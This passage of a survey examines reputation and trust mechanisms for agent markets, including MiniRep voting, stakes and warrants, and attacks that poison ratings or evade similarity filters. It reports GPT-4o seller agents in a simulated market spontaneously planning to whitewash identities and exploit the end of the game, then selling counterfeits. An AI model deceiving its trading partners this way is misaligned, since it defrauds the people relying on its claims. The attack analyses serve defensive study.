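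He and colleagues discuss attackers that know about A-Trust but don't test the method against them. They argue that an attacker would need access to the system to refine its messages, and they consider such access unrealistic. But A-Trust reads messages with a public model, and its data and code are online, so an attacker could build a copy and try messages until one passed. He and colleagues also acknowledge that harmful messages are harder to catch when they closely resemble honest ones.

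### MiniRep, which checks answers before counting votes

MiniRep combines a check of the current answer with a record of past conduct. It is meant for the situation in the earlier circle's centre example, where three malicious agents with excellent records outvote seven honest ones.

Zhang and colleagues first give each answer a quality score q between 0 and 1. Most of the score comes from a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to estimate whether an answer is correct. The rest depends on how well the answer agrees with the other agents' answers. A second small network checks for suspicious behavior, such as an attempt to override instructions or a false claim that everyone agrees. If an answer looks both wrong and suspicious, the system can flag it.

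The agent's weight in the vote is then

weight = historical weight × e<sup>3(q − median q) − 8 × risk</sup>

Suppose the three malicious agents each have a historical weight of 1 and the seven honest agents each have 0.3. On history alone, the malicious agents win by 3 to 2.1. If their wrong answer has a quality of 0.2 and the median quality is 0.7, each of their weights shrinks to e<sup>−1.5</sup>, or about 0.22, and they lose by 0.67 to 2.1 before any penalty for risk. A flagged answer has a risk of at least 0.9, and a further penalty divides its weight by 100, so its agent has almost no influence however good its record is.

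MiniRep also limits the combined influence of agents that run on the same model, so three such agents with equal weights count as 1.11 agents. Finally, it keeps seven of the ten agents and counts their weighted votes.

After the vote, MiniRep updates two records of each agent's quality. The long-term record works like a Beta score that starts with 12 imaginary answers of quality 0.3. The short-term record moves 30% of the way towards a worse answer but 8% of the way towards a better one. Suppose an agent gives 30 answers of quality 0.8 and then one of 0.2. Its long-term record falls from 0.66 to 0.65, while its short-term record falls from 0.76 to 0.59. The agent then needs 18 more answers of quality 0.8 to bring the short-term record back to 0.75. A flag also restricts the agent for at least three tasks. The historical weight combines both records with the agent's past flags.

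Zhang and colleagues tested seven attacks, with three malicious agents out of ten:

- Random coordinated: all the attackers give the same random wrong answer.
- Optimized coordinated: they search for the wrong answer that will do the most damage.
- Diverse collusion: they give different arguments for the same wrong conclusion.
- On-off: a delayed attack, which starts after 30 honest tasks.
- Adaptive: after the same 30 tasks, only some of them attack at a time, chosen according to MiniRep's current records.
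- Arithmetic operator: an attacker changes one operation in an honest answer.
- Boundary value: an attacker changes a limit or constant in an honest answer.

They combined each attack with four mixes of strong and weak agents and four choices of which agents were malicious. This gives 112 attack conditions for each of three sets of 100 tasks. The sets cover competition maths, programming and labeling emotions in text. The table compares MiniRep with the Beta score, EigenTrust and a vote in which all agents count equally. Scores are percentages, and the second column gives the number of conditions behind each average.

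| Attack | Tasks (conditions) | MiniRep | Beta | EigenTrust | Equal votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Maths (4) | 66.8 | 55.3 | 56.0 | 59.3 |
| First five attacks, averaged | Maths (80) | 62.1 | 54.5 | 43.7 | 45.8 |
| Arithmetic operator | Maths (16) | 61.0 | 53.7 | 38.8 | 39.9 |
| Boundary value | Maths (16) | 62.4 | 54.3 | 36.8 | 37.2 |
| Diverse collusion | Maths (1) | 73.0 | 54.0 | 47.0 | 53.0 |
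| Optimized coordinated | Emotions (1) | 33.0 | 35.8 | 21.9 | 18.6 |
| On-off | Programming (4) | 81.5 | 76.5 | 79.3 | 46.0 |
| Adaptive | Programming (4) | 81.0 | 78.5 | 80.3 | 80.0 |

MiniRep beat all seven of its rivals in 84 of the 112 maths conditions. But most of its advantage in maths comes from picking better answers rather than from resisting attacks. It led the Beta score by 11.5 points when nobody attacked and by 7.6 points on average under attack, because attacks lowered MiniRep's results by 4.8 points and the Beta score's by 0.9.

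Keeping track records helped against the on-off attack. With equal votes, the programming score fell to 46%, while each of the three methods that keep records stayed above 75%. The adaptive attack was much weaker, and even equal votes scored 80% against it. In programming, every method also ran each program on the examples in the task description, an outside check that reputation cannot influence.

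The comparison also used a simplified version of EigenTrust. It had no pre-trusted agents, and because the agents didn't rate one another, it worked from the same quality scores as the other methods.

MiniRep doesn't have access to the right answers to the tasks, but it needs a small model that can recognize them. In maths, this model gave low marks to 98% of the attackers' answers and to about 45% of all the others, some of which were wrong. The combined detector flagged only about 35% of the attackers' answers in maths and 10% in programming. All the record-keeping methods received the small model's marks after each vote, but only MiniRep used them before the vote. The tests don't separate the effect of using the marks early from the effect of the reputation records.

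MiniRep also depends on the other agents being mostly honest and competent, because agreement with them counts towards an answer's quality score. With only weaker agents, it scored 35.7% in maths under attack, slightly less than the Beta score's 36.0%. Its detector can flag at most three answers out of ten, which is the number of attackers in the tests. With four attackers, at least one would always escape detection, although its answer could still get a low quality score.

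The limit on similar agents works only if the system knows which model each agent runs on. Zhang and colleagues consider this a reasonable assumption where a registry records each agent's model, but an attacker could register three copies of one model as three different models. They also left out the debate. The agents answered once and MiniRep counted the votes, so the malicious agents had no chance to talk the honest ones out of a correct answer.

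## The case for checks that do not rely on ratings

MiniRep got most of its lead in maths by marking each answer before counting the votes. Some designers go further and argue that an attacker will manipulate any score built from evidence it can write, whatever the formula, so trustors need evidence that the attacker can't write or can't afford.

### Why a better formula may not help

False ratings are cheap to submit. *AgentValve* (2026) puts the median fee for submitting a feedback record to a public agent registry at 5.5 cents on the Ethereum blockchain and 0.42 cents on BNB Chain. A thousand false ratings would therefore cost $55 on Ethereum and about $4 on BNB Chain, whether the attacker uses them to get a $10 job or a $100,000 one. *AgentValve* adds that such a registry does not limit how much a buyer can lose by trusting a high score.

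A better scoring formula makes an attacker buy more ratings, but the 200 ratings that overcame TRAVOS's discounting in the earlier example would cost $11 at Ethereum prices, plus whatever the new accounts cost.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes an agent that inflates its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Filtering out false ratings doesn't stop this because, as in an on-off attack, every rating is true.

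Ratings are only one basis for trust. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) cites a list by Hu and Rong that also includes credentials, an agent's claims about itself, cryptographic proof, stakes, and limits on what the agent may do. Designers can match the check to the risk, as in a scheme described in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) that uses customer ratings for low-risk tasks. For high-risk tasks, other agents re-run the work and stake money on the result, or the provider supplies a cryptographic proof or a secure chip's signed record of the program it ran.

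### Stakes that a cheat can lose

A stake is money that an agent deposits and loses if someone proves that it cheated. Suppose cheating on a job earns an extra $100. If cheats are always caught, any stake above $100 makes cheating unprofitable. If only one in ten is caught, the stake must exceed $1,000 for cheating to lose money on average.

*AGNT2* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a blockchain network on which agents hire and pay one another. An operator puts the transactions in order, publishes the resulting balances and posts a bond. For the next hour, anyone can download the transactions and re-run them. If the results differ, the operator loses its bond and the network reverses the settlement. The check needs only one honest watcher, not an honest majority. Ruan and Zhang haven't yet built the part that re-runs disputed transactions.

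AGNT2 also requires a minimum stake for every identity, so an attacker with 50 identities has to lock up 50 stakes. At $100 each, that comes to $5,000. If the attacker can withdraw the stakes later and could have earned 5% a year on the money elsewhere, locking it up costs about $21 a month, which is a much weaker deterrent than losing the $5,000.

Re-running a computation can prove that the operator's arithmetic was wrong, but identifying many kinds of cheating requires judgement. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes that an agent forfeit its bond to an insurance pool or to the harmed party if an independent AI overseer verifies that the agent acted maliciously or negligently. This covers more kinds of harm, but attackers can then try to fool the overseer.

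### Warrants in a market of language models

A warrant is a stake on a single claim. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen et al., 2026) tested warrants in TruthMarketTwin, a simulated market where GPT-4o agents play all the buyers and sellers. In each round, sellers choose what quality to produce and what quality to advertise. Buyers see the advertised quality, the price and the seller's past ratings, but learn the true quality only after buying. The platform fixes the prices, so sellers can cheat only by lying about quality.

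In the version with warrants, a seller can deposit $8 behind a claim of high quality. A buyer can challenge the claim for $1 and receives the $8 if it was false. The seller earns the following on each item:

| Item sold | No warrant | Warrant, and the buyer challenges |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, advertised truthfully | $4 | $4 |
| Low quality, advertised truthfully | $1 | $1 |
| Low quality, advertised as high | $6 | −$2 |

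Without a warrant, a seller earns the most by lying. With one, a lying seller earns an average of 6 − 8q dollars, where q is the share of buyers who challenge. An honest seller earns $4, so honesty is more profitable once more than a quarter of buyers challenge. Buyers have good reason to do so, because a deceived buyer loses $4 without a challenge and gains $3 with one.

The researchers also asked sellers about their plans before they acted. Nobody had told them to cheat, but in the market with ratings alone, every seller planned to exploit the end of the game. Sellers intended to whitewash in 63% of cases and planned to exploit the opening rounds, before any ratings were visible, in 43%. These figures measure stated intentions, and the questions may have planted some of the ideas, but sellers also re-entered the market and sold counterfeits. Human sellers behave similarly. Lei and colleagues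 cite an eBay study in which the negative feedback sellers received rose by 44% before they left.

The table shows the averages over five runs of each market.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Items sold | 357 | 462 |
| Items sold under a false claim | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Warrants cut the share of sales made under a false claim from 13% to 3%, and both sides gained. The effect was less clear when the researchers let sellers exchange messages and used that channel to put them under financial pressure. In that market, there were between 7.4 and 9.8 false sales with ratings alone, fewer than the first market had even with warrants. Adding warrants cut that number to zero when the pressure came from higher platform fees and to 1.0 when it came from debt, but only from 9.8 to 8.0 when it came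 from a price war. The number of false sales therefore depended heavily on features of the market other than warrants. Lei and colleagues treat their results as directional evidence, which seems right for five runs of one model.

The simulated platform had access to the true quality of every item, so it judged every challenge correctly. A real platform would make mistakes, and each challenge it wrongly upheld would cost an honest seller the profit from two sales.

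### Robots that judge the signal

Robots can use evidence from the physical world. *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks* (Akgün, Aydın et al., 2025) studies agents that must agree on a number, such as a direction of travel. At each step, every agent replaces its value with a weighted average of its own value and its neighbours'. A malicious neighbour that keeps sending an extreme value can pull the whole group towards it. Older defences throw out the highest and lowest values, but they need many links between honest agents and a limit on the number of attackers.

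In this model, an agent also gets a trust observation between 0 and 1 about each transmission it receives. The observation can come from the radio signal. If one robot pretends to be ten, all ten signals arrive from the same direction. If a robot lies about its position, its signal arrives from a direction that doesn't match the position it claimed. *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) uses the same kind of evidence. Each robot collects its own observations, so the network doesn't need redundant links.

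A single observation is noisy, so each agent works as follows:

1. Add each new observation to a running total for that neighbour.
2. Find the neighbour with the highest total.
3. Trust every neighbour whose total is within a threshold of the highest. In the tests, the threshold after n observations was √(1.005 n ln n).
4. Average only with the trusted neighbours.

The totals of two honest neighbours drift apart by chance, but slowly enough that the growing threshold allows for it. An attacker's total falls behind at a rate proportional to how often it attacks. If honest transmissions average 0.7 and attacks average 0.3, as in the tests, an attacker that never stops falls another 0.4 behind at each step and typically drops out after about 19 steps. One that attacks half the time lasts about 120 steps, and one that attacks a tenth of the time lasts about 5,400.

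Akgün and colleagues prove that honest agents will, after some finite time, classify all their neighbours correctly and reach agreement, even if attackers coordinate and choose when to attack based on their own past actions. The proof doesn't need an honest majority, but it does require that the honest agents form a connected network, that attacks have a lower expected trust value than honest transmissions, and that attackers keep attacking often enough. The guarantee holds if the probability of an attack at step t shrinks like 1/t<sup>0.4</sup>, but it doesn't cover an attacker whose probability shrinks like 1/t.

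In a simulation with 20 honest agents and 30 malicious ones, almost all the classification errors had disappeared by step 200, and the honest agents had nearly agreed on a value. But that value differed from the one they would have reached without attackers, because the attackers had influenced the average before the honest agents excluded them. Attackers that took longer to catch shifted it further. Agents can reduce this shift by collecting observations for longer before they start averaging.

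The simulation assumed the difference that the proof needs, because it drew trust observations at random from 0.4 to 1 for honest transmissions and from 0 to 0.6 for attacks. Real signals may not show this difference. A captured robot that uses its own identity and reports its true position, but lies about what its camera sees, sends the same kind of signal as an honest robot, so its total would never fall behind. Software agents that exchange messages over the internet have no comparable signal to check.

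### Trust without recommendations

Lygizou and Kalles (2025), in *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems*, remove the raters. In their model, Create Assemblies, a trustor broadcasts a task and each nearby provider decides whether it is good enough to take the job. For each customer and task, the provider keeps a weight w between 0 and 1 that estimates its own chance of success, and it accepts if w is at least 0.5. Afterwards the customer reports how the job went, and the provider adds 0.1(1 − w) for a success or subtracts the same amount for a failure.

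A new provider starts at 0.5, so one failure takes it to 0.45 and it stops accepting that task. A provider at 0.9 falls to 0.89 after one failure and would stop only after 17 in a row. To deal with this, the 2025 version adds a rule that a provider classes itself as bad after any job with a performance of zero or less, on a scale from −10 to 10, and turns down all but the least demanding requests until it does better.

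Lygizou and Kalles compared Create Assemblies with FIRE in a simulated market based on the one Huynh and colleagues used. In a stable market, customers using Create Assemblies did better in every interaction except the first. The same was true when providers switched at random between good and bad performance. FIRE did better when up to 30% of providers were replaced in each round, because new providers had to discover their own abilities from scratch.

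Agents don't pass on recommendations, so they can't bad-mouth a provider to one another. A customer can still lie to the provider itself, but the provider then lowers its weight for that customer, which Lygizou and Kalles see as a built-in penalty for lying. However, the provider also sets its weight for each new customer to the average of its existing weights. If a good new provider's first customer falsely reports a failure, the provider's average is 0.45, and it turns away everyone else who asks for that task until it does well on an easier one. A competitor could use a few fake customers to keep honest new providers out of work.

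Under this model, the trustor also no longer chooses the provider. Lygizou and Kalles argue that this makes on-off attacks and whitewashing pointless, because a good record no longer wins any work. But a dishonest provider can get work without a good record by ignoring its own weights and accepting every request. Lygizou and Kalles didn't test this, since every provider in their simulations was honest. To deter dishonest providers, they suggest fees or credits that a cheat would lose, which would bring back stakes.

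### The limits of stakes and proofs

Rich attackers can afford stakes, and Ruan and Zhang describe a well-funded attacker as "bounded but not excluded". Higher stakes would stop more attackers but also burden honest agents. Gatta and colleagues warn that excessive collateral could defeat its own purpose if tying up the money costs more than honest work earns. For example, an agent that earns $40 a year from honest work on a $1,000 deposit could earn $50 by putting the money in a bank at 5% instead.

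Checking is also expensive, because re-running every job roughly doubles the cost of the work. Checking one job in ten is much cheaper, but the stake then has to be at least ten times what a cheat could gain.

Some work can't be checked by re-running it. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a second run gives a different text and the mismatch proves nothing. For such agents, AGNT2 can prove only that everyone followed the procedure: the buyer's payment was locked, the reply answered the request and the output was available to download. A translator that delivers a fluent mistranslation on time still gets paid. Ruan and Zhang rely on reputation to deter this and rate their own protection against it as low. Cryptographic proofs and secure chips can similarly show which model produced an answer but not whether the answer is right. A trustor therefore still needs ratings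 or a judge for much of the work that language-model agents do.

Stakes also shut out honest newcomers who have no money, but those who can post a stake can use it from their first sale, before they have the history that ratings require. In TruthMarketTwin, buyers saw no ratings in the opening rounds, but sellers could offer warrants immediately. Each warrant covers only one item, so a seller with $8 to spare can back its first claim without a deposit large enough to cover everything it might sell.

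## Can any method withstand poisoned ratings?

Nobody can re-run or verify much of the work agents do for one another, so trustors will keep using ratings that attackers can fake. How far a false rating moves a score depends first on how many honest ratings the trustee already has.

If five accounts each give a seller a false bad rating, the seller's plain Beta score falls from 0.99 to 0.94 if it has 100 honest good ratings, but from 0.75 to 0.33 if it has only two. Short records are common in real markets. On Bitcoin-OTC, the average user received six ratings in just over five years. For a seller with six good ratings, the five false ones would cut the score from 0.88 to 0.54, and at the median Ethereum fee they would cost the attacker about 28 cents.

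Sparse evidence also weakens the defence, because methods such as TRAVOS need a long shared history to catch a liar.

### A filter that fails at one half

A filter that compares ratings with one another needs no history. It can use k-means, the clustering algorithm that Jayasinghe used to label pairs of devices, to sort a trustee's ratings into two clusters. It then treats the larger cluster as honest and averages only those ratings.

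Suppose 20 raters judge a seller, and the honest ones give 0.9 while the liars give 0.1. With 9 liars, the filter returns 0.9, while a plain average would be 0.54. With 11 liars, the filter returns 0.1, while the plain average would be 0.46. The liars have no effect on the filter's score until they make up half of the raters, and beyond that point they alone decide it.

Honest customers often disagree, which lets a minority of liars distort the score. Suppose seven honest customers give 0.9, five honest customers who had a poor experience give 0.5, and eight liars, 40% of the raters, give 0.3. The algorithm puts the liars in the same cluster as the disappointed customers, because 0.5 is closer to 0.3 than to 0.9. That cluster has 13 members, so the filter keeps it and returns 0.38, although the honest average is 0.73. The liars would have done less damage by giving 0, because the tightest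 grouping would have isolated them and the filter would have returned 0.73.

Even when nobody lies, the filter can inflate a score. With only the 12 honest customers, it discards the five disappointed ones and returns 0.9. This would benefit a seller that cheats a minority of its customers.

### Direct and indirect attacks on fairness-goodness

The fairness-goodness algorithm weights each rater instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. An attacker can rate the target directly, attack indirectly by making the target's honest raters look unreliable, or do both.

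Suppose ten honest raters have each given the target and four other sellers a rating of 1, so every goodness and fairness score is 1. Five attacking accounts then join, and all their false ratings are −1. The table gives the target's goodness after the two formulas converge, rescaled from between −1 and 1 to between 0 and 1.

| Attack by five accounts | False ratings | Target's score |
|---|---|---|
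| None | 0 | 1.00 |
| Direct, from new accounts | 5 | 0.77 |
| Direct, from accounts that have rated the other four sellers truthfully | 5 | 0.66 |
| Indirect: new accounts rate only the other four sellers | 20 | 0.86 |
| Mixed: new accounts rate all five sellers | 25 | 0.67 |

A plain average under either direct attack would be 0.67, so the algorithm protects the target somewhat against new accounts and not at all against established ones. A new account's only rating disagrees with everyone else's, so its fairness drops to 0.23. An established account has four accurate ratings to offset the false one, so its fairness is 0.81, barely below the honest raters' 0.87. An attacker can easily establish an account by copying the general opinion of a few well-known sellers, because the algorithm doesn't check that a rating followed a real sale.

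The indirect attack uses false ratings to lower the other four sellers' goodness, which makes the honest raters' praise of those sellers look inaccurate. The honest raters' fairness falls to 0.72, so their praise of the target counts for less. This attack takes many more false ratings than the direct attack and does less harm, but it is harder to spot because the target's own record shows only ten ratings of 1. A plain average isn't open to this attack, since ratings of other sellers can't affect the target's average.

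EigenTrust with pre-trusted peers handles the same five accounts differently. If no trusted peer has ever given a new account any trust, that account's own trust is zero and its ratings have no effect, however many accounts the attacker creates. The same rule prevents unknown honest customers from warning others. Because EigenTrust ignores distrust, even a trusted rater can harm a peer only by giving its trust to others. Attackers therefore have to earn trust before they can do damage, as the spies in Kamvar and colleagues' simulations did.

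### What TrustGuard's filter removes

Attackers can insert fake ratings into the data used to train learned models. Wang and colleagues trained TrustGuard on the first seven snapshots of each Bitcoin market and tested it on either the eighth or the last three together. They counted users as good if they had more positive ratings than negative ones. For bad-mouthing, they gave 10% of the good users as many fake negative ratings as each had connections. For good-mouthing, they gave fake positive ratings to every bad user in the test set, because there were few of them. They also tested intermittent bad-mouthing, which occurred in every other snapshot.

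The attack is heavy for the users it targets. The average Bitcoin-OTC user has about 12 connections, six ratings given and six received. If targeted, that user would get about 12 false bad ratings on top of the six honest ones. If all six honest ratings were good, the user's Beta score would fall from 0.88 to 0.35.

The table shows how much TrustGuard's similarity filter raised the MCC, compared with a version of TrustGuard that takes a plain average under the same attack. It also shows the average weight the model gave to a false rating on Bitcoin-OTC.

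| Attack | Gain in MCC from the filter | Weight of a false rating without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad-mouthing | 6.85% | 0.249 | 0.147 |
| Good-mouthing | 4.83% | 0.362 | 0.241 |
| Intermittent bad-mouthing | 7.21% | not reported | not reported |

If these gains are relative, like the paper's other improvements, a gain of 6.85% would raise an MCC of 0.36 to about 0.38. The filter helps, but a false rating still keeps 59% of its weight under bad-mouthing and 67% under good-mouthing. Because the comparison is with an undefended model rather than with clean data, the gains show how much the filter improves performance but not how much the attack reduces it.

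Good-mouthing did less damage than bad-mouthing, even though its false ratings had more weight. Positive ratings outnumber negative ones by nine to one on Bitcoin-OTC, so another positive rating gives the model little information compared with a negative one.

Splitting the history into snapshots also seems to help. Even without its filter, TrustGuard did better under attack than Guardian and GATrust did without an attack. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attention mechanism, which weighs the snapshots, dilutes poisoned ratings that appear in only one or two of them. The filter also improved Guardian and GATrust when the researchers added it.

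### Slow poisoning and uncertainty in DGTEN

Usman and Lee tried to make the similarity filter harder to fool by measuring similarity in two ways. One is cosine similarity, shifted so that it runs from 0 to 2. The other is a version of Jaccard similarity, which measures how far the values in two embeddings overlap. The model sets each measure to zero if it falls below a threshold, which on Bitcoin-OTC is 1.4 for cosine and 0.05 for Jaccard. It then combines the two values, c and j:

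weight = (c² + j²) / (c + j)

A rater with c = 1.6 and j = 0.6 gets a weight of 1.33. A rater with c = 1.3 and j = 0.3 fails the cosine test, so c becomes 0 and its weight is 0.3. The model removes a rating only if it fails both tests. Because the Jaccard threshold is low, an attacker that fails the cosine test will often keep a reduced weight.

The four simulated attacks are bad-mouthing, good-mouthing, intermittent bad-mouthing and slow poisoning. In the first three, the experimenters attack 10% of the good or bad users. Slow poisoning is good-mouthing that grows over time. In snapshot t out of T, the experimenters choose up to 15% × t/T of the bad users at random and give them false positive ratings. With ten snapshots, the share rises from 1.5% to 15%, so the ratings never jump.

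On Bitcoin-OTC, DGTEN kept between 94% and 98% of its clean performance in predicting the next snapshot under good-mouthing or slow poisoning, and about 94% under intermittent bad-mouthing. Poisoning the market gradually therefore gave the attacker no obvious advantage over doing it all at once.

Two choices in the experiment made the defender's job easier. The experimenters picked the attackers farthest from each target in the network, which should be the easiest for a similarity filter to detect. A real competitor probably shares customers with its target. The experimenters also chose the cosine threshold that worked best under attack, but an operator doesn't know the attack in advance.

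DGTEN's advantage over TrustGuard also shrank under attack. On clean data, its MCC for the next snapshot was about 12% higher than TrustGuard's in both markets. Under attack, the lead was 8.3% for good-mouthing and 11.2% for intermittent bad-mouthing on Bitcoin-OTC, and 3.8% for bad-mouthing and 4.5% for intermittent bad-mouthing on Bitcoin-Alpha. The comparison is rough because the clean figures are averages over more snapshots, but it suggests that DGTEN's lead comes mostly from better predictions in general rather than stronger resistance to attacks.

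DGTEN also estimates its uncertainty about each user. It represents a user by a set of averages and a set of standard deviations, and passes both through the network. In principle, this could warn a trustor that a score depends on doubtful evidence. Using one record per user per snapshot, Usman and Lee flagged every record in which the user's average uncertainty was above 0.4, which came to 7,542 of 47,048 records (16%). They interpret repeated spikes between the third and seventh snapshots as possible signs of compromise.

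The way the model combines uncertainties gives some reason for caution. A user's standard deviation at each layer starts as a weighted average of its neighbours' standard deviations. If these are all 0.5, the average is 0.5 no matter how many raters the user has or whether they agree. The model then applies learned weights, which may partly compensate for this. A Beta distribution, by contrast, always narrows as consistent evidence accumulates.

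### CAT with up to 20% false links

The CAT study by Wang and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison of learned models. It compared CAT with TrustGuard and with Medley, a GNN that uses the exact time of each rating and has no defence against false ones. The researchers used Epinions, where 9,163 users had formed 311,158 trust links, and trained the models on the earliest 70% of the links. They then added false links equal to 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the original number. The largest addition would be about 62,000 links, which would cost about $260 at the BNB Chain fee for feedback.

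The measure is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). The model ranks each real trust link in the test set among 100 randomly chosen pairs of users who have no link. A link in first place scores 1, one in second place 0.5, and one in tenth place 0.1, and the MRR is the average of these scores. "New users" in the table are those with no interactions in the training data.

| Model | Users | MRR, clean | MRR, 20% bad-mouthing | Largest drop, bad-mouthing | Largest drop, T-Spear |
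|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medley | Known | 0.476 | 0.408 | 14.34% | 7.75% |
| TrustGuard | Known | 0.496 | 0.453 | 8.62% | 5.87% |
| CAT | Known | 0.603 | 0.607 | 0.95% | 3.39% |
| Medley | New | 0.198 | 0.172 | 13.34% | 12.23% |
| TrustGuard | New | 0.257 | 0.225 | 12.49% | 10.97% |
| CAT | New | 0.408 | 0.389 | 4.63% | 5.49% |

None of these drops is severe. TrustGuard's fall from 0.496 to 0.453 is like a true link slipping from an average rank of 2.0 to 2.2 out of 101. TrustGuard and CAT lost more on new users than on known ones under both attacks, and so did Medley under T-Spear. A model has no record of a new user and has to infer everything from the people around them, so poisoned ratings elsewhere in the network matter more.

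CAT's loss on new users also levelled off. It lost 2.3% at the smallest dose and only another 2.3 percentage points as the dose quadrupled. Medley and TrustGuard each lost about 4% at the smallest dose and at least 12% at the largest.

Much of CAT's resilience probably comes from the variety of its data. It uses 265,189 product ratings as well as the trust links, and the bad-mouthing attack left the ratings untouched. The 62,000 false links therefore make up about 10% of CAT's training data, compared with 17% for a model trained only on trust links. Removing CAT's ability to distinguish users from products made it noticeably weaker under attack. A defence that filters links by cosine similarity, as TrustGuard does, brought slight gains but didn't match CAT.

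### Why some poison helped

For known users, CAT's MRR fell slightly at the 5% dose and then rose above its clean value, to 0.614 at the 15% dose. Wang and colleagues found two causes for the rise. The clean network consisted of 100 unconnected groups, which the false links joined into two. A GNN learns by passing information along links, so it could now share information among more users. Also, about a quarter of the false links joined users roughly as similar as those joined by genuine links, so these links did little harm.

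This is more likely with Epinions, because its data contain only trust links and the experimenters used random unlinked pairs to represent distrust. The model learns from an added link that two people are connected, whatever the attacker intended. New users didn't benefit, and their scores fell at every dose.

On Bitcoin-Alpha, DGTEN also performed 2.3% to 2.9% better under good-mouthing than on clean data. About 94% of that market's ratings are positive, so the extra positive ratings mostly matched the existing ones. Average performance over all users can rise this way even as it falls for the few users the attack targets.

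### T-Spear and a better-informed attacker

T-Spear, an attack that Lee, Lee and Shin published in 2024, tries to lower the model's overall accuracy, whereas the group of accounts in the bad-mouthing test damages particular users. Its attacker is the stronger one described earlier, which sees the whole network but not the model's design. The attacker uses a substitute model, called a surrogate, to choose which false links to add, under four constraints that keep the links inconspicuous.

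T-Spear did less damage than plain bad-mouthing to Medley and TrustGuard, but more to CAT. Wang and colleagues suggest that the surrogate resembles CAT more than it resembles the other two. If so, the size of TrustGuard's 5.87% drop for known users reflects both its robustness and its mismatch with the surrogate, and an attacker whose surrogate was built like TrustGuard might do more damage. The attack's constraints also limit its strength, since the most damaging links may be too conspicuous to use.

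Wang and colleagues also designed the adaptive attack mentioned earlier, which blurs the product categories that CAT relies on. It works as follows:

1. Pick two of the 25 categories at random.
2. Recruit users who are very active in one of them.
3. Have each of these users rate randomly chosen products in the other category.
4. Spread the dates of these ratings evenly over the whole history.

The attack did more damage than bad-mouthing or T-Spear, even though it uses no false trust ratings. The largest drop was 3.72% for known users and 8.33% for new ones. Without the component that weighs the categories, the drops were 11.45% and 9.77%. The attackers chose the categories and products at random, so a more careful attacker could probably do more damage.

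All these attacks spread their false links over time, and CAT may be weaker against attacks that don't. To save computation, it uses only the 30 newest interactions around each Epinions user. Thirty false ratings of one user, posted just before the model processes the data, could therefore displace every honest interaction. Even a long record would not protect an established user.

### TCHG and the weight of unreliable raters

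Liao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *TCHG*, argue that a model shouldn't blend all evidence into a single weight. TCHG asks whether the sender of a message is reliable, whether its recent behaviour looks normal, and what the context is. It uses the answers separately. The sender's reliability, τ, controls a gate that decides how much of the message gets in:

gate = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(τ − 0.45)/0.2</sup>)

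The gate lets through 88% of a message from a sender with a reliability of 0.85 and 12% from one with a reliability of 0.05. It lets through almost 10% even from a sender with zero reliability, and 94% from one with perfect reliability, so ten of the worst senders together have about as much influence as one of the best.

The model then divides the sum of the messages by the number of senders, so an attacker can also weaken the honest signal by adding accounts. Suppose a user has ten reliable neighbours with gates of 0.9, and an attacker adds 90 accounts with gates of 0.1. The honest messages add up to 9, as do the false ones, but the model now divides by 100 instead of 10, so the honest signal shrinks to a tenth. The fairness-goodness formula has the same flaw because it divides by the number of raters, so even an account with zero fairness dilutes the honest ratings. In TCHG, the behaviour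 check can weaken the false messages further, but it doesn't change the divisor.

TCHG calculates a user's reliability from the trust links they receive and give, how active they are, and how long they have been active. An attacker can produce all of these by linking its accounts to one another and rating products for a few months. As with the fairness-goodness algorithm, established attackers would do more harm than new ones.

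On clean Epinions data, TCHG ranked links better than CAT, with an MRR of 0.717 against 0.603 for known users and 0.477 against 0.405 for new ones. It also gives each prediction an uncertainty score. When Liao and colleagues discarded the most uncertain half of the predictions, the rest had an MRR of 0.970 for known users and 0.753 for new ones. A trustor could use these scores to decide which trustees to check by other means.

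Poisoned training data could mislead the uncertainty score too. TCHG trains this score to match the gap between the predicted probability of trust and the recorded answer. Suppose the model predicts 0.9 for a pair whose data records a trust link that doesn't exist. The gap from the recorded answer is 0.1, so the model learns to give a low uncertainty score, although its real error is 0.9. False ratings had the same effect on the Beta score in the earlier example.

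### Which scores degrade gradually

The published figures for learned models can't be ranked against each other or against the older methods. TrustGuard's 6.85% is a gain in MCC over an undefended model, on a market that records explicit distrust. CAT's 0.95% is a loss in MRR compared with clean data, on a network that records only trust. The attackers' budgets also differ, since one depends on each target's connections and the other on the size of the whole network.

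The simpler methods can be compared fairly on one small case. The table shows how each method scores the earlier seller with ten honest good ratings as more and more accounts each give it a bad one. All scores range from 0 to 1.

| Method | No false ratings | 5 | 9 | 11 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain share of good ratings | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Clustering filter | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
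| Fairness-goodness, new accounts | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Fairness-goodness, established accounts | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| EigenTrust, accounts that nobody trusts | no change | no change | no change | no change | no change |

Among the methods that use ratings from strangers, the clustering filter performs best until dishonest raters become a majority, after which it performs worst. Fairness-goodness declines smoothly, but against established accounts it does no better than counting ratings. EigenTrust and maximum flow don't decline at all here, because they give no weight to accounts without a link from someone trusted. Both get worse only as honest agents come to trust attackers, and maximum flow limits how much the attackers can then gain.

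Among the learned models tested against the same attacks on the same data, CAT degraded most gracefully. It lacks the guarantee that maximum flow provides, but it can make a prediction about a newcomer that maximum flow would score zero. An operator that mainly fears easily created new accounts has good reason to prefer a score that starts from trusted agents. If attackers are more likely to buy established accounts or build them slowly, using several kinds of evidence helps because attackers then have to fake all of them.

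## Can collusion be detected, or only made expensive?

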